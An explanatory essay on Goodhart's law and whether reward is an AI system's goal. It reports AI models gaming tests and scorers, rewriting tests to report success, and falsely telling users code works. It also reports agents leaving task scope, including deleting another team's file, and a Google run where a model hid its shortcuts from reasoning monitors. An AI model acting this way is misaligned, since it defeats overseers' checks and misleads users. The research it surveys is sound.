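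Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it supports, and anyone who thought that enough extra papers could compensate would reject it. Still, it makes clear what the disagreement is about, and the members of a department would probably find it easier to say whether enough extra papers can compensate than to write down a utility function for research. The results also apply only to the end point of optimisation. A department might stop long before that, and the theorem doesn't show how quickly the harm arrives.

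### Correlated proxies

People often use a proxy that is not part of the goal, since it tends to accompany something they care about. Reward hacking means getting high reward in ways that designers did not intend, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) bases a new definition of it on such proxies.

Neth shows that the theorem covers an extreme case, in which people care only about *x* and the optimiser maximises only *y*. If both use the same limited resources, *x* is an ignored feature and falls to its minimum. *x* and *y* may have risen and fallen together for years while nobody was trying to maximise either. The correlation disappears because the optimiser now takes resources from *x* to increase *y*.

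YouTube may be an example. Google treated watch time as a sign of how happy viewers were with the videos. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, later said that this metric favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who believed that other media were lying to them kept watching YouTube. Thomas and Uminsky report this as a side effect of the metric. Chaslot's account is an insider's explanation, not a measurement, but watch time could plausibly rise without viewers becoming any happier.

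### Can anyone locate the breaking point?

A proxy may help at first and do harm later. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance when to stop pursuing a proxy with general-purpose AI systems, which developers train for a wide range of tasks.

In mathematical work on proxies, the error is the difference between the proxy and the goal. The effect of pursuing a proxy depends mostly on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. For instance, if extreme luck is much more common than extreme ability, the very highest test scores will mostly belong to lucky pupils.

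When extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy, optimising the proxy remains useful. Mathematicians call this benign Goodhart. In weak Goodhart, extreme errors are relatively more common, so the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero and further optimisation achieves nothing. In strong Goodhart, the correlation becomes negative, so further optimisation makes performance on the goal worse, in some cases without limit. The proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions.

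A developer would need to know how the errors are distributed to tell which case applies. Maier and colleagues argue that she can't know this, because nobody can write human goals as a mathematical function, which is also why she needed a proxy. They think strong Goodhart is a plausible default, since errors can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves out. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

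The argument is too strong, because people can learn something about the error without a formula for the goal. They can compare a proxy with a goal case by case, as OpenAI's engineers did when they read the programs that SWE-bench Verified had marked wrong. But this is only a partial answer, because ordinary cases reveal little about the rare extremes where the worst errors occur. The same problem limits Maier and colleagues' suggestion to stop early and leave a safety margin, since it's hard to know how large the margin should be without some idea of where the danger begins.

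Neth considers a less demanding policy of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start to get worse, and then looking for a better one. This requires only a rough sense of whether people are getting closer to the goal. He admits that this may be hard to judge, because damage may come late or have another cause, and that an AI system might not let people switch it off.

### The case for proxies

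None of these writers concludes that people should give up metrics. Neth points out that we often use a proxy because the true goal is too complicated to measure, and that doing so sometimes makes things better. He defines the loss from using a proxy as the true utility of the best feasible state minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. In his example, this is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Measuring beauty and pursuing the real goal would be worthwhile if the measurement itself reduced utility by no more than that. If it reduced utility by more, the proxy would be the better choice.

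Thomas and Uminsky think metrics help people test their hunches, and recommend using several at once and combining them with descriptions of people's experience. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. Seven measures are harder to manipulate than one. Neth accepts that using several measures helps but notes that they can still omit something nobody knows how to measure.

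Some alignment researchers accept Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem but doubt that an imperfect proxy must be disastrous in practice. The theorem assumes that an optimiser can vary every feature independently, subject only to the budget, but many things people value are hard to separate. For example, publishing better articles may be the easiest way for a website to get more engaged readers. A weak optimiser can then pursue a slightly wrong proxy and still do roughly what people wanted.

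On this view, more capable AI systems will be better at separating the features, so the same proxy will become less safe over time. But they may also become better at learning what people want. Which effect will be larger is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't answer. The doubters could be right about today's systems and still be wrong about later ones.

### A training run at Google

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of improper shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

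Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. Someone who judged the training run by the model's vocabulary would have thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the total number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

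In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty also caused the 26% rise, and the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. But the episode is a clear case of causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of causal failure is a teacher who changes her pupils' grades, which doesn't improve their learning and makes the grades a less useful sign of it. Google does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gives this run as an example of why.

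### Harm without confusion, and confusion without harm

Pursuing a proxy can damage the goal even when no one mistakes the proxy for the goal. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when someone optimises a number, while the fallacy of misplaced concreteness concerns what people take the number to be. It follows from these definitions that proxy failure and confusion can each occur without the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, for example, includes a goal, a proxy and a budget, but no one's beliefs. The features the proxy ignores fall just as far if the person who chose it knows exactly what it leaves out.

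Thomas and Uminsky describe cases that illustrate both possibilities, though they do not use Whitehead's term. In several American states, teachers and principals altered their pupils' test scores after officials made scores the main way to judge teachers. They knew that changing a score taught the pupil nothing, but the changes still harmed honest teachers. When the pupils' scores fell back to normal under an honest teacher the next year, she seemed to have taught them badly and could lose her job.

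The other case comes from a study of medical records by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer. They used a statistical model to find factors that predict a stroke, and some of the best predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause. The records showed only who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and had a billing code for stroke added to their chart, not who had suffered a stroke. The model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care.

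Anyone who treats the codes as strokes makes Whitehead's mistake in a fairly pure form, because a stroke is an event in someone's brain and the code leaves out almost everything about it. The software did optimise the model to predict the codes well, but someone could make the same mistake by reading a table of codes before any model was fitted.

Confusion can still make proxy failure worse. A manager who has forgotten that the measure isn't the goal has no reason to check whether pursuing the measure is damaging the goal, so she is unlikely to stop in time. The American bank Wells Fargo chose cross-selling, or selling further products to existing customers, as a measure of long-term customer relationships. Under intense pressure to raise the number, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without customers' consent. The employees almost certainly didn't believe they were building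 relationships. Their managers may have believed it, or they may have only wanted the number to go up.

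## Is a reward signal a goal?

The employees at Wells Fargo knew before they acted which sales figure their managers wanted to see. An AI system trained by reinforcement learning may not know about its reward at all. The algorithm uses the reward to adjust the system after it acts, and the system can learn this way without ever representing the reward.

People who call reward a system's goal may mean that it expresses what the designers want, that the trained system wants reward, or that reward is a kind of utility function. Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a robot might get a reward whenever it drops trash in a bin. Its designers may want a clean room, which requires more than putting trash in bins. The robot may learn to pursue putting trash in the bin and be indifferent to the reward. And the designers may have chosen the size of the reward to make the robot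 learn quickly, rather than to measure how good it is to bin a piece of trash.

### One step of training

In a simple policy-gradient method, a system has adjustable parameters θ, which determine the probability π(*a*) that it takes an action *a*. It tries an action and receives a reward *r*, and the algorithm then changes the parameters by

Δθ = α × *r* × ∇log π(*a*)

Here α is the learning rate, which controls the step size. The last term is the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, which gives the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely.

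Suppose a system can take action A or action B and has one parameter for each, θ_A and θ_B. The probability of A is e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B). Both parameters start at zero, so each action has a probability of 50%. The system takes A and gets a reward of 1. The gradient is 0.5 for A's parameter (one minus A's probability) and −0.5 for B's. With a learning rate of 1, the parameters become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises to 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Taking A again and getting the same reward would raise it to about 82%. If the first reward had been zero, the probability would have stayed at 50%.

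The formula contains the action and the number, but not the reason for the number. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give AI systems the motives their designers intend, gives an example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A system gets points when its code passes a set of tests, and it can pass them by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. The probability of A rises to 73% whether A is a real solution or the replacement of the tests.

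The same arithmetic shows how reward differs from a utility function. Someone who thinks A is one point better than B could score them 1 and 0, or 0 and −1, without changing the ranking. But if the system tries A first, the first pair of scores raises the probability of A to 73%, while the second pair changes nothing. The two pairs have the same effect on average, once we include the cases where the system tries B first. Still, in any single step the reward sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces an action, whether or not anyone meant it as a judgement of the outcome.

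### Turner's argument

The AI researcher Alex Turner drew broader conclusions from this mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner thinks many experts read such statements as descriptions of what trained systems try to do, and admits that he did too, even after a doctorate on the theory.

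He calls a system a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He doubts that training will usually produce one. Suppose someone trains the trash robot by pressing a button that delivers the reward. While the robot is putting trash away, its computations are mostly about trash and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has not been rewarded for thinking about the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of binning trash, so a robot that already cares about binned trash has a reason to leave the button alone.

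Training selects systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean they will have reward as their goal, because training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If a system gets reward only when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object around, then training favours reaching the place and reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. He also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make this their main aim. This comparison shows that selection for an outcome doesn't always produce something that aims at it, but it can't show how often training will produce a reward optimiser.

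Theorems also show that certain algorithms end up with a policy that maximises reward. Turner answers that the theorems' conditions do not hold for systems acting in the world. Under those conditions, a person would eventually travel across the world to take cocaine if it were rewarding enough. A real system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so it would never find some of the most rewarding things.

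Turner also argues that reward is better understood as a reinforcement schedule than as a utility function. Designers already treat it this way when they use reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps. They might reward the robot for approaching the bin, although nobody values that for its own sake.

Turner does not mention Whitehead or call the mistake reification. He comes closest when he warns that the word "reward" suggests pleasure, and proposes "cognition-updater" instead. Reification would be an odd name for treating reward as real, because reward is an actual number that affects training. The name fits better when an observer sees that a system gets high reward, which summarises many separate actions, and infers that a desire for reward inside the system produced them. That would resemble the inference from test scores to *g* that Gould criticized.

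### Could training still produce a desire for reward?

Turner's own qualifications suggest one reply. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, and he says he has not analysed what happens when developers start from a language model that has already learned from text. He also grants that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen computations about reward, since tasks such as solving mazes and writing sonnets have little else in common. Developers now train language models in much this way. Such a model has also learned from a great deal of text about tests and graders, so it may already have computations about scoring that the first rewards could strengthen. This weakens the analogy with the trash robot, which had no such computations when its training began.

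Byrnes gives a different reason for doubt in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He has in mind systems with a value function, a learned part that estimates how much reward a plan will bring and so determines which plans seem good. After each experience, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the reward. A simple version of the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

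Suppose the designers have overlooked a shortcut that earns a reward of 1, and the system initially values it at 0. After one try it values the shortcut at 0.1, and after twenty tries at about 0.88. As long as learning continues, the system's motives fit the reward function more closely, including where the designers got it wrong. For example, if people's approval is part of the reward, a capable system might find ways to force people to approve. Such a system wouldn't need a concept of reward, but it would be hard to distinguish from one that wanted reward.

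This is a good argument that Turner's robot may not keep its harmless motives for ever. But it concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built, with algorithms like those Byrnes attributes to the human brain. Byrnes also recognises that a system might preserve its motives. He has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and a system with enough foresight could similarly avoid experiences that would change its motives. Developers could try to stop the updates, but Byrnes expects this to create other problems, because a system whose motives stopped developing early might apply them badly in unfamiliar situations.

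Part of the disagreement is about the word "goal". It can mean a target state, which is a situation a system acts to bring about, or a success metric, which is a quantity for judging how well things are going. For the trash robot, binned trash may be the target state and reward the success metric. A system that keeps learning must divide its time between using methods that already work and trying new ones, and it needs a common quantity to compare the two. Reward can therefore be a goal in the sense of a success metric even if the system never aims at it. This seems right for systems that keep learning, but once developers freeze a model's parameters, only the target states it has acquired can guide what it does.

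Some alignment researchers replied to Turner that they already understood this and that calling reward an "objective" was harmless shorthand. The shorthand is harmless if they never draw conclusions from it. But someone who predicts that a robot will seize its reward button because reward is its objective is drawing a conclusion from the shorthand, and needs a further argument.

### Rewards as metrics

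The claim that reward expresses what designers want raises the same problems as benchmark scores, often because the same kind of tool produces both rewards and scores. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that evaluation metrics already do this job. Both score the quality of a text, but developers use the reward model's scores to update the language model and the metric's scores to report its performance.

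Researchers have nevertheless studied the two largely apart. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of citations were between the fields. The figure is rough because he identified each field by words in titles and abstracts, such as "reward" or "metric". He also ran a three-year-old translation metric on a test for reward models, in which the task is to pick which of two translations human raters preferred. On difficult translations into Chinese, the metric was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so the result shows that reward-model researchers had overlooked a useful tool, but not that the tool is generally better.

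Earlier researchers had used metrics directly as rewards. Some of these metrics counted the words that a text shared with a reference text, and models learned to produce clumsy sentences that scored well. Gehrmann wants the fields to share their methods, but he cites Goodhart's law as a reason not to substitute one tool for the other. Developers who train and judge a model by the same metric will miss any flaw in that metric that the model has learned to exploit.

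David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, have proposed turning a user's goal into a reward. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Byrnes objects that a system could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton allow for errors in their first formula and suggest using the user's satisfaction to correct it. Byrnes worries that a capable system could manipulate the user's satisfaction too.

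### How often models cheat

Reward hacking originally meant exploiting a flawed reward during training. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes treats the term as a near-synonym of Goodhart's law and notes that its meaning has recently drifted. Evaluators now also apply it to cheating by finished models, even though the test doesn't use a reward to train them. The rates they report therefore measure tendencies a model already has.

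Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. The estimates are imprecise, but not enough to explain this gap of 62 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for instance, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

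Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it as cheating. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. That agent may have cared only about free space. The rates show that models differ greatly in how often they take improper shortcuts, but not how many of those shortcuts are related to a score.

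AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a similarly broad definition: a model cheats if it leaves the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An AI monitor identified the cases and may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this weakness by planting known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one, though even perfect detection would show only what the model did.

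The differences in cheating rates between models count against the simple theory that reinforcement learning inevitably makes a system pursue its score by any means. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating.

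### Looking for a motive

Turner's definition suggests a direct test of whether reward is a model's goal. Researchers could make the model choose between a high score on an unfinished task and a finished task with no score. Ordinary cheating rates do not settle the question, because a model that cheats to pass a check may be pursuing the score or may be treating passing the check as what the task requires.

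Models may cheat because they misunderstand what people allow. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this on 22 models, using 23 cybersecurity tasks and three versions of the instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% at baseline and 8.5% under the strictest version, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Unclear rules may explain much of the difference, but a model whose only goal was to pass would also have had a reason to obey that warning. Unclear rules can't easily explain the cheating that remained. Four models cheated more under some of the added instructions.

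*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Vaid then changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected".

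An agent that cared only about acceptance should have avoided a method that had just failed. This suggests that many agents were imitating what they saw, although some may have disbelieved the label or expected the visible tests to matter more. The agents were not indifferent to acceptance, which did make copying more common. The habit also carried over to new problems. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

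In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident that July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. This is the clearest sign of interest in scoring itself, but knowing how the scorer works is equally useful to an agent whether it values a high score for its own sake or wants to pass for some other reason. METR has urged AI companies to investigate which "motives" lie behind serious incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

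### Who commits the fallacy?

Turner, Byrnes and Gehrmann do not apply Whitehead's term to rewards, but some of the people they criticize commit the fallacy as he defined it. A designer commits it if she sees that a program earned full reward and concludes that it works, without considering what the tests left out. A manager makes the same mistake when he dismisses angry letters because the survey result went up. A designer who uses the tests knowing that they are incomplete does not make this mistake.

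Treating reward as a utility function can be a similar mistake. It is useful for some purposes to describe training as maximising a quantity, just as it was useful for physicists to describe matter as simply located. But this description omits which actions the system tried and which computations the rewards strengthened. These determine what the system will do in a new situation, so a designer goes wrong if she forgets that the description leaves them out.

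The system itself need not be mistaken. The two-action system that reached 73% had no beliefs about tests or programs, so it could not have confused them. A more capable model might understand that rewriting the tests does not fix the program, and rewrite them anyway. It would commit the fallacy only if it represented both the test result and the working program, and mistook the first for the second. A model might do this if it tried to repair the program itself, saw the tests pass, and wrongly told the user that the program worked.
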